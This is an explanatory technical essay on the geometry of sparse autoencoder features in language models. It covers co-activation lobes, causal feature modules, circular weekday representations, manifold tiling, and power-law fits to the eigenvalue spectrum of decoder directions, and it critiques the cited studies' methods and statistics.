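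A short calculation supports the figure of 0.06. If two clusterings each split N features into two equal groups, shuffling the labels makes the mutual information vary with a standard deviation of about 1/(√2 · N), which is 0.000043 for N = 16,384. Dividing by ln 2, the maximum mutual information between two such clusterings, gives 0.000062 on the adjusted scale, so 954 standard deviations come to 0.059.

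For two equal groups, a value of 0.06 means that the activity label and the direction label agree for about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. This is certainly not luck, which would rarely shift the agreement by one percentage point with 16,384 features. An SAE four times as large with the same 64% agreement would score about 3,800 standard deviations, although its lobes would match its geometry no better. The number of standard deviations measures confidence that the link is not zero, and it grows with the number of features.

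The balanced accuracy of about 0.8 looks better, partly because the tasks differ. Clustering by cosine finds the most prominent division in the feature directions, which may not be the one between code and prose. Logistic regression is trained on the lobe labels, so it can search for the axis that best separates the lobes.

Even so, a small separation is enough to reach 0.8. Suppose that the directions in each lobe scatter evenly, with the typical deviation of 0.021 along any axis, and that the centres of the lobes differ along only one of the 2,304 axes. The best possible classifier is right 80% of the time if the centres are 0.035 apart. A classifier fitted to a sample needs a somewhat larger separation, since it has to estimate the axis. At a separation of 0.035, the average cosine between two features of the same lobe exceeds the average across lobes by only 0.0006.

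This arithmetic helps explain a result that seems to contradict the lobes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports on SAEs for Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The features form modules that are active together, but UMAP maps of 4,608 decoder directions showed no structure. Cosines within modules exceeded cosines between modules by only 0.075 standard deviations. In the two-lobe example above, the corresponding gap is even smaller, about 0.03. A classifier can therefore do well even when the average gap is small, and the two findings may differ less than their descriptions suggest. Some difference probably remains, because the lobes in Gemma show up as regions on a map made with t-SNE, an algorithm similar to UMAP.

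Li and colleagues also varied the number of clusters up to about 1,000, and the scale for adjusted mutual information in that comparison ends near 0.2. Shared activity thus predicts only a limited part of the clustering by direction. The claim that correlations between features account for the geometry would need a much closer match, or at least a better way of measuring the correlations.

### Weak nulls and a chosen number of lobes

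Shuffled labels and random directions are baselines in which a feature's direction has nothing to do with when it fires. Few people would expect that of a trained SAE. Because the SAE learns its directions from activations, almost any regularity in training could link the two, whether or not the link involves subject matter.

Firing frequency could plausibly produce such a link. Phi favours pairs of features that fire about equally often, so the lobes may partly sort features into common and rare ones. Li and colleagues also ranked the features of a different layer 12 SAE by frequency, and found that those in one third of the ranking pointed more along the main axes of the activations. If lobes and directions both depend on frequency, they will agree even if neither reflects the subject of the text. Shuffling labels only among features of similar frequency would test this, but Li and colleagues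 don't report such a control.

The SAE could also create some of the closeness between features that fire together. In an experiment with five artificial features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when an SAE was allowed too few active features, it mixed the directions of correlated features, and mixed them more as the correlation grew. Retrained SAEs and randomised language models would be stronger controls than random directions.

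The number of lobes is also a choice, because spectral clustering, like K-means, returns however many groups the user requests. A jump in the eigenvalues, as in the four-feature network, would be evidence for a particular number, but Li and colleagues do not report looking for one. They claim only that co-occurring features cluster in space at a coarse enough scale, which is weaker than claiming that the dictionary has two or three parts. They also say there may be no single right scale for studying features.

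The groups also depend on how similarity is measured. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each feature of a GPT-2 Small SAE as a network of the tokens that appear near its strong activations. Clustering these networks produced families for heavy punctuation, languages and scripts, and code-like templates, which clustering by cosine similarity between decoder vectors did not recover. This was a proof of concept on an artificial corpus, but it suggests that features can fire in similar kinds of context without sharing a region of activation space.

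Researchers sometimes look for the same structure in a table of cosines. If the groups are real, listing features by group produces blocks of high values along the table's diagonal. An informal study found this pattern for five family relations in embeddings learned from synthetic family trees. The average cosine was about 0.72 within categories such as the nuclear family and 0.18 between categories. But five relations form only ten pairs, and the categories were known in advance, so the result illustrates the pattern more than it supports lobes in a language model.

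### Firing together and having the same effect

Li and colleagues call their lobes functional only in the sense that the features in each lobe fire in the same blocks of text. The function of a part usually means what it does. A feature for semicolons and a feature for copyright notices may both fire in source code, but removing them should change quite different predictions.

Features with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that a high cosine between two features doesn't establish that they are active on the same tokens or that one influences the other. Two features can also jointly activate a third even if each has a low cosine with it.

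Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the effects of features directly. They worked at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three SAEs of about 65,000 features each. For every text c in which feature j was active, they ran the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction with feature j removed. They then compared the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token:

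Δⱼ(c) = logits without feature j − logits with feature j

Starting both runs from the reconstruction keeps the SAE's own error out of the comparison.

Removing feature j at layer 12 changes the activation by −fⱼdⱼ. The direction dⱼ is fixed, so only the size of this change varies between texts. Later layers combine the change with the rest of the text, and its effect on the logits may differ from one text to another. To measure this variation, Hoang and colleagues scaled every effect to length one and averaged the cosine over all pairs of texts. An average near 1 means the feature pushes the output in a consistent direction. For the remaining features, they looked for other simple shapes, such as two opposite directions, several separate directions or a subspace of few dimensions. They call the method feature-effect geometry analysis.

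Hoang and colleagues examined two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features carry stored facts, and the researchers selected these for their role in the model's knowledge of which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. These were active in at least 90% of examples of a task such as copying a word from a random sequence or completing a rule about invented words.

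Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data across the three SAEs had a consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure. Among 239 pointer-like selections, three had a consistent direction, three more had effects in a low-dimensional subspace, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the shapes. It makes sense that a copying feature would lack a consistent direction, because it has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

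In a task where words in the prompt determine a label, removing nine inconsistent, pointer-like features from one SAE cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. A set of features can therefore be essential to a task even when the individual features have no fixed effect on the output.

The shares depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, on at most 64 texts per feature, and on how they selected the features. They did not study lobes, but if one feature with a fixed direction can have effects in many directions, a feature's lobe is poor evidence of what the feature does to the output.

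### Groups tested by intervention

Finding features that fire together can be a useful first step towards identifying groups with known effects, if researchers then test the groups. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such groups in Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave the model short prompts, for example about the capital of China, and kept the five strongest features at each token and layer. They linked features in adjacent layers if their strengths rose and fell together across the prompt (correlation above 0.9). They then discarded features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and kept the connected groups that remained.

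When Deng and colleagues switched off groups of features, only a few groups for each prompt had a marked effect. Some of these had a clear role. For example, switching off the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. For facts about countries, swapping the country worked 96% of the time, swapping the relation (such as from capital to language) worked 93% of the time, and swapping both worked 90% of the time. For verbs, the corresponding rates were much lower, at 48%, 23% and 19%.

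Unlike lobes, these groups are found by matching feature activity token by token over a handful of prompts, and they contain few features and span many layers. Deng and colleagues also picked the final groups partly by their effects. None of the groups they found for Spain had a feature whose automatic description mentioned Spain, which is another reason to be cautious about names. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom also find clusters of co-occurring SAE features and argue that some features may only make sense when interpreted together.

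Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied the idea at a much larger scale, using a model's own neurons instead of SAE features. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, keeping five per layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This corrects for neurons that are listed often and so appear together by chance, which is also why phi is preferred to a raw count. The links therefore connect neurons that influence the same predictions, a stronger condition than firing together.

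The choice of scale mattered less for Shilov and colleagues, because they clustered the network at six levels of detail and pooled the results. They then tested every group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction and keeping it preserved the prediction when most other neurons in the same layers were turned off. One group of six neurons makes the model more likely to follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Without it, the model completes "play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

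Thousands of groups did something recognisable, but a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts. The share fell to 3.3% when Shilov and colleagues required at least twelve layers. Language models contain recurring groups with a clear effect, but those found so far are small and explain a minority of predictions.

A lobe in the two-way partition has around 8,000 features, so tests on small groups reveal little about it. A direct test would remove many features from the code and mathematics lobe and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting code and at predicting prose. The control should remove an equal number of features from outside the lobe, matched for frequency and strength as in the experiments of Hoang and colleagues. Even a large loss on code would be weak evidence that the geometry matters, because removing features that fire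 in code is likely to hurt code prediction whatever their directions.

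## Small groups of features that share a subspace

Some groups of features, larger than analogies but smaller than lobes, together describe one quantity. The best-known example is the day of the week. A single direction can represent only one number, so it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a line even though the days are adjacent. A circle keeps every day next to the days before and after it, but it needs two dimensions, so the features that describe it must span at least a plane.

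### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched SAE dictionaries for such groups without choosing the concepts in advance. They worked in three steps:

1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity, either with spectral clustering or by linking every pair above a threshold and taking the connected groups.
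2. Rebuild each activation from the features of one cluster alone, skipping tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Compute the principal components of the rebuilt activations and look for shapes.

The argument for using cosine similarity is based on sparsity. Two features could span the plane of the weekdays, but both would have to fire for most of the days. The sparsity penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns many features in the plane, each close to one part of the circle. Neighbouring features then have high cosine similarity, so clustering should put them together.

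In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 clusters held the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, respectively, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles of days and months. If points were placed at random around a circle, the seven days would fall into calendar order, in either direction, once in 360 arrangements, and the twelve months once in about 20 million. The order of the months is strong evidence against chance, even after allowing for the 1,000 clusters and for the choice of the clearest view of each.

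The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the cluster is active. This also sets the radius of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

### A test for shapes that do not split

Any two features span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional quantity from two unrelated one-dimensional ones. They call a quantity reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts a and b that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be independent, while dog breeds could be parts that are never active together, if each breed has its own direction.

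The definition of an irreducible feature excludes some circles. Four equally common seasons, evenly spaced on a circle, are the corners of a square. If the square is rotated so that its sides line up with the axes, its corners are the four combinations of two independent yes-or-no variables. A perfect circle of seasons would therefore be reducible, unlike a circle of seven days.

Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points f that fit in a narrow band around some line:

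|v·f + c| < 0.1 · √(average of (v·f + c)²)

where v and c set the line's direction and position. A high separability index and a low mixture index indicate a quantity that does not split. (The name of the separability index is misleading, since a *low* value means that the parts separate.) The weekday cluster has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48. Seven equally common days, exactly on a circle, would have a mixture index of 2/7, or 0.29, because no such band holds more than two of them. Weak activations near the tip of the cone probably explain part of the gap.

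Ranked by a combination of the two scores, the cluster for days came 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th. When the scores were combined differently, months fell to 105th. The scores help narrow a search, but many clusters that nobody could interpret score just as well. Engels and colleagues do not know whether those clusters are meaningless, have shapes in more than two dimensions, or represent something that people do not recognise.

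### Moving a day around the circle

The cones and circles could still be by-products that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

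In Mistral and Llama, the researchers found the plane in which the activations for the starting day form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point within the plane from the SAE cluster also left the original answer below the new one, by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. When the researchers reused both planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32 logits, while the fitted plane had no effect. This is causal evidence, which the lobes lack, but it applies to the plane as a whole and not to the angles between the features in it.

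Positions between the days also have meaning. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday.

### Covering a curve with straight directions

An SAE has only straight directions to describe a manifold, which is a curved shape with few dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can do this.

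In compact capture, the same small group of features spans the space around the manifold and represents every point on it. For example, four features pointing up, down, left and right would capture a circle. Opposite directions need separate features because feature strengths cannot be negative. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. In shattering, each feature fires only on its own small stretch of the manifold, such as a single day. In dilution, many features fire on overlapping stretches of different sizes, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

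Bhalla and colleagues first used artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, combined a few of them in each data point and trained SAEs with 512 features. SAEs that could use very few features at once shattered the shapes. Compact capture worked best with about four active features, and larger numbers led to dilution. The shapes were the same throughout, so the arrangement of features depended partly on how many the SAE could use at once.

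They then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours form smooth curves and surfaces. They trained five kinds of SAE, with 64 to 256 active features, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution.

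Most SAEs learned to represent calendar years with some features for the last digit, which fire once every ten years, and others for the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the same study, describes a similar division for temperature, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the scale and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is reasonable, but neither indicates that the two features belong to the same scale.

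This makes the groups harder to find. Features that capture a manifold compactly may be almost perpendicular, and features that tile distant parts of it may be too, so clustering by cosine can miss both. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features fire on the same activation, using the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it does not. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the feature fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures its direct link to feature j after accounting for all the others. The links are mostly positive in compact capture, because the features fire together, but strongly negative in shattering, because a token about Monday is rarely also about Thursday. We can therefore also identify a group by finding features that systematically do not fire together.

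Bhalla and colleagues compared this measure with four others on three features each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising links and the probability that one feature fires given another separated the three groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test used only nine hand-picked features, and Engels and colleagues did find weekdays using cosine similarity, so cosine probably works for some manifolds and SAEs and fails for others. When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and also found a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

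### How redundant the groups are

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) explain why training might favour tiling even when compact capture is possible. Suppose two perpendicular features span a plane, and an activation of length 1 lies halfway between them. Rebuilding it takes a strength of 0.71 on each feature, a total of 1.41. A third feature pointing in the same direction as the activation would need a strength of only 1. An SAE that penalises the sum of the strengths can therefore lower its loss by adding the third feature, even though the first two already span the plane. They prove this for any number of dimensions above one, assuming that the SAE finds the best possible strengths for each input.

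They also derive how many features tiling takes. If a quantity has d dimensions and only k < d features may describe it at once, the number of features needed for an error of at most ε, on activations of length t, is at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. With one active feature, halving the error roughly doubles the minimum number for a circle (d = 2) and quadruples it for a sphere (d = 3). Once k reaches d, this pressure disappears.

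To look for such redundancy in published SAEs, Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions and kept clusters of more than three features. For each cluster, they divided the number of features by the number of principal dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B.

A cluster of mutually perpendicular features, which has no redundancy, has a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5 rather than 1, because the method ignores a fifth of the variance and standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average direction, which removes one more dimension. Seven features evenly spaced around a circle would score 3.5, and 24 would score 12. The median for Mistral is only slightly above the level of perpendicular features, and the median for GPT-2 is well below the score of a cleanly tiled circle. A few heavily tiled clusters could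 still exist, since they would barely affect the median. The two models are also hard to compare, because Dalili and Mahdavi used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and a cosine threshold of 0.5 for Mistral.

One remedy is an SAE whose basic unit is a small subspace. In the GPT-2 version, 4,096 groups of six directions replace 24,576 single features, and only the 20 groups that respond most strongly to each token are active. Sparsity depends on the number of active groups, so using several directions within a group does not reduce it. Training also penalizes groups that use more dimensions than they need.

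The new design improved most clearly on feature absorption, which happens when a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because more specific features fire instead. A feature for words that start with S, for instance, might not fire on "short". The table compares the new design with three standard SAEs at the same number of active directions, 120.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Subspace SAE | Standard SAEs |
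|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters of words | 11.3% | 21.7–37.5% |
| Absorption, families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4–55.2% |
| Model's predictive performance kept | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

Groups chosen to detect a family, such as weekdays, also identified the specific member with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best standard SAE using up to six features. This comparison favours groups, because six features that are each good at detecting weekdays in general may not be good at telling them apart. With a budget of 24 directions, the gap narrowed, with groups reaching 94.8% and the standard SAE 86.7%.

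The method therefore helps to keep related values together, but it reconstructs activations less accurately and a short description fits each unit less well. With 60 active directions, however, one standard design had slightly less first-letter absorption than the method (9.1% against 10.7%). Keeping related values together also doesn't prove that the model itself computes with subspaces. Interventions such as those on the weekday circle are more relevant to that question. In Mistral, removing the part of an activation that lies in the subspace for months cut the probability of predicting a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace left it unchanged.

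### Clustering by subspace

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used another method, k-subspace clustering, to search for groups. It works like K-means, but represents each cluster by a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre, and assigns each decoder direction to the subspace closest to it. This avoids one problem with cosine similarity, because two perpendicular features in the same plane can share a cluster even though their cosine is zero.

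Levinson was looking for simplices, which are triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives. A model could represent the probabilities of three possible situations as a point in a triangle. Each corner would mean that one situation is certain, and the centre would mean that all three are equally likely. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences do form such shapes. In a test on one such transformer, with five hidden processes running at once, Levinson's method recovered all five without supervision.

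Levinson then applied the method to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with 16,384 features divided into 512 and then 768 clusters. A small neural network fitted a simplex to the activations rebuilt from each cluster. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 features each, looked enough like a simplex to test further. As a null model, he shuffled the features into random clusters of the same sizes, and only three passed the same screen. If real and random clusters were equally likely to pass, real clusters would make up at least 13 of the 16 passes about 1% of the time.

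A cluster could look like a triangle just because its features tile a region, with each feature already containing all the useful information about its own part. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature does. Three clusters passed this test near the corners and four passed it in the interior. Two of these passed both, so five clusters passed at least one. No random cluster passed either test according to the reported scores and the main text, but according to one caption, a random cluster passed the interior test.

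Five of the 13 real clusters passed and none of the three random ones did, but this is weak evidence of a difference. If passing were unrelated to being real, and five of the 16 clusters passed, all three random clusters would still fail 29% of the time. Two of the random clusters are also about twice as large as the largest real candidate. And a position in a triangle combines information from several features, so it could outperform any single feature even if the triangle had no special role. Comparing it with the best combination of two or three features would be a tougher test.

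In the last test, Levinson pushed activations towards a corner and asked another language model whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Only one cluster had both a predictive advantage and a steering score (0.42) above the random clusters' scores (0.15 to 0.36). Its six features seem to describe grammatical person ("I", "you", or someone else). Even for this cluster, the judging model could rarely recognise the corner for "you" in ordinary text, and the predictive advantage held only near the corners. Of the 13 candidates, five passed one functional test and one passed two. Levinson calls the results preliminary.

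### Do manifolds crowd out rare concepts?

If an SAE can always lower its loss by tiling a common manifold more finely, it may spend features there that could have gone to rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this concern into a model of how a dictionary divides its features. If concept i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ features, then

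total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where N is the size of the dictionary and Lᵢ is the remaining loss on concept i. If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and the best strategy is to cover the N most common concepts. A larger dictionary then finds proportionally more.

For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies and losses both follow power laws:

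pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and Lᵢ(n) ∝ n^−β

A large α means that frequency drops quickly from common to rare concepts, and a small β means that the benefit of further tiling fades slowly. The number of concepts found grows in proportion to N if β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is less than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, making the dictionary 100 times as large yields only about 25 times as many concepts. In a simulation with 100 million features, so many features tiled a single common manifold that the SAE found only 3 million concepts.

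Whether this happens depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points of a circle with a fixed radius, the loss kept falling as they added features, up to dozens of them. For spheres in more dimensions, it kept falling up to at least 10,000 features, and β was only about 0.05 for those with six to eight dimensions. But when the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

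The encoder is a likely explanation. Its weighted sum and threshold pick out a small arc only if all points have the same length, because an activation of length 2 at 60 degrees from a feature's direction gives the same sum as one of length 1 along it. Such an encoder therefore cannot produce the ideal strengths that Dalili and Mahdavi assume in their proof. Activations in the cone of weekdays do vary in length, so Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against the concern.

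Evidence from real SAEs is mixed. The dilution Bhalla and colleagues observed in Llama shows that SAEs use more features than necessary to represent manifolds, but not that the excess keeps growing with dictionary size. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. On a log–log plot, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. Under their formula, however, the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Taken literally, such a slow decline would favour new concepts over further tiling for any positive β. Both readings are uncertain because tiling itself changes how often features fire.

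Michaud and colleagues also looked for feature directions that lie close together in the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but very few were extremely close. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE where the researchers checked whether these features fired, which had about 262,000 features in total, they never fired in 250 million tokens, so they were not helping to tile anything.

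This is good evidence against very fine tiling of simple curves. On a circle, evenly spaced features have cosines above 0.97 with their neighbours only if there are at least 26 of them. Coarser tiling would not be detected, since seven features evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours. Many concepts with a few surplus features each could still take up a large part of a dictionary.

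## The eigenvalue spectrum of the feature directions

Parallelograms, lobes and circles are made of particular groups of features. Li and colleagues also measured the shape of the whole cloud of feature directions, regardless of what any feature means. The cloud is wider along some axes than along others, whereas directions that filled the space evenly would form a round cloud. The widths shrink so regularly from one axis to the next that Li and colleagues compare the cloud to a "fractal cucumber".

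### Variance along each axis

The measurement starts from the covariance matrix of the N decoder directions:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ − m)(dᵢ − m)ᵀ

Here m is the average direction. For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the variance of the cloud along v. The eigenvectors of C are the cloud's principal components, or principal axes. The eigenvalues are the variances along these axes. Listed from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ …, they form the eigenvalue spectrum.

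Every feature direction has length one, so the eigenvalues add up to 1 − ‖m‖², where m is the mean of the directions. The spectrum therefore describes how a nearly fixed amount of variance is spread across the axes. For example, six directions that form an opposite pair along each of three perpendicular axes have three eigenvalues of 1/3. If the pair on the third axis moves onto the first, the eigenvalues become 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

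If m is close to zero, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared cosine over all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) includes a short proof that this average is smallest exactly when all the eigenvalues are equal. The spectrum is therefore flat exactly when the root-mean-square cosine is at its lower limit, which is about 0.019 for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions.

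A power law is a spectrum in which λᵢ is proportional to i^−α. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

log λᵢ = c − α log i

Researchers usually estimate α by fitting this line with ordinary least squares. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses the same regression to measure how concentrated a language model's representations are. Li and colleagues fitted the line to the 100 largest eigenvalues, because the smallest ones drop abruptly in any finite sample. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B they found a slope of −0.47, the steepest they report.

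### What random directions would give

Even random directions do not have equal eigenvalues. A finite sample is by chance a little wider along some axes than along others, and principal component analysis looks for exactly those axes. Random matrix theory predicts the size of this effect. Divide every eigenvalue by the average eigenvalue, and call the result x. For a large random cloud with equal spread in every direction, the values of x follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose density is

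p(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πγx)

with γ = d/N and x± = (1 ± √γ)². No eigenvalues fall outside the range from x₋ to x₊, apart from tiny fluctuations at the edges.

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, γ is 0.141 and its square root is 0.375. The relative eigenvalues therefore run from 0.625² = 0.39 to 1.375² = 1.89. The hundredth largest is about 1.69, so the largest is only about 1.1 times as big. The law strictly describes Gaussian vectors, while decoder directions have length one. The difference is negligible because the lengths of Gaussian vectors vary by only about 1.5% in this many dimensions.

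A slope of −0.47 gives a much larger factor of 100^0.47, or about 8.7. The table compares the two cases. Its last two rows assume that the slope continues through all 2,304 axes, which Li and colleagues do not claim.

| | Random directions | Slope of −0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue ÷ hundredth | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| First width ÷ hundredth | 1.05 | 3.0 |
| Slope fitted to the first 100 | −0.03 | −0.47 |
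| Variance along the first 100 axes | 8% | 18% |
| Root-mean-square cosine | 0.021 | 0.028 |

Chance cannot explain a gap of this size, so the cloud is elongated, though it is far from flat. The first 100 axes would hold less than a fifth of the variance, and the typical cosine between two features would rise by less than 0.01. The elongation would be hard to notice when comparing features in pairs. It becomes obvious only when thousands of small departures from roundness add up along the same axes.

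Borobia and colleagues found further evidence against roundness in 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders. They did not fit slopes. For each direction they computed its leverage,

hᵢ = dᵢᵀ (Σⱼ dⱼdⱼᵀ)⁻¹ dᵢ

which is large when few other features point the same way. A perfectly flat spectrum gives every feature the same leverage, d/N. From the leverages, they calculated a ratio that is 1 when all are equal and rises as they spread apart. Random directions of the same number and dimension scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, while the published matrices scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018.

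Unequal leverage shows that a spectrum is not flat, but a spectrum can also be uneven when every direction has the same leverage. For example, four directions in a plane that point left and right at 30 degrees above and below the horizontal all have a leverage of 0.5, although the horizontal variance is three times the vertical variance. The leverage test therefore supports the claim that SAE directions are unevenly spread, but it doesn't show whether their eigenvalues follow a power law.

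### Is it a power law?

It is much easier to show that the cloud isn't round than to show that its eigenvalues follow a particular curve. The fit covers ranks 1 to 100, over which the eigenvalues vary by slightly less than a factor of ten. Many smooth curves look fairly straight on log-log axes over so short a range.

A stretched exponential is one example:

λᵢ ∝ exp(−c·i^b)

On a log–log plot, this curve bends downward throughout and has no constant slope. Yet a straight line fits it well by the usual measure, R², the share of the variation in log λ that the line accounts for. Over a large number of ranks, the result is

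R² = (1 + 2b) / (1 + b)²

regardless of c. With b = 0.2 the line accounts for 97% of the variation, and with b = 0.4 for 92%. A high R² is therefore weak evidence for a power law, particularly because sorting the eigenvalues guarantees a steady decline.

The spectrum could also plausibly follow a log-normal curve, a power law that breaks into two slopes, or a power law with an exponential cutoff, or it could come from a nearly round cloud with a few strong axes. The last possibility would change the interpretation most, because a few strong axes could each have their own cause, such as a split between code and prose, while a true power law would suggest that one process shapes many axes.

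One simple check is to measure the slope separately at each rank. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, define such a local exponent as

α(k) = −∂ log λₖ / ∂ log k

A true power law has the same exponent at every rank k. Solutions for simplified networks show that different parts of one spectrum can have different exponents. In a reanalysis of recordings from the visual cortex of mice, a well-known case of a power-law spectrum in a brain, a broken power law fitted better than a single one.

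The standard formal tests for a power law come from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, and a Python package for heavy-tailed distributions implements them. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) cites both. The method estimates where the power law begins, measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted distribution, and checks how often simulated power-law data produce a gap at least as large. It then uses likelihoods to compare the power law with other distributions. These tests use the distribution of the eigenvalues rather than their ranks, so a rank slope of −0.47 corresponds to a density that falls as λ^−3.1.

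These tests assume that the data are independent draws, however, and the eigenvalues of a random covariance matrix are not independent because they repel one another. A better simulation would repeatedly draw 16,384 directions from a distribution whose true spectrum is the fitted power law, scale them to length one and compute their eigenvalues. If the real spectrum departs from the line more than nearly all the simulated ones do, the power law fails. The same procedure could test each rival curve.

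A researcher could also reduce sampling noise by finding the principal axes from half of the features and measuring the variance of the other half along them. Chance elongation in the first half would not carry over to the second, so most of the noise would cancel.

Li and colleagues don't report any of these comparisons, and neither does the main replication. The phrase "approximate power law" in one of Li and colleagues' captions fairly describes a nearly straight line, but it doesn't establish the mechanism or the self-similarity that "fractal" implies.

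### A replication with steeper slopes

Peter and Søgaard (2025) repeated the measurement in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs they trained on the second-layer residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features. These were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. They kept 64, 128 and 256 features respectively, or about 0.4% of each dictionary.

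They fitted three separate power laws:

| Quantity | Ranked items | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the decoder directions | Principal axes | −0.54 to −0.72 | 0.916–0.922 |
| Average squared strength | Features | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.741–0.857 |
| Firing frequency | Features | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.868–0.887 |

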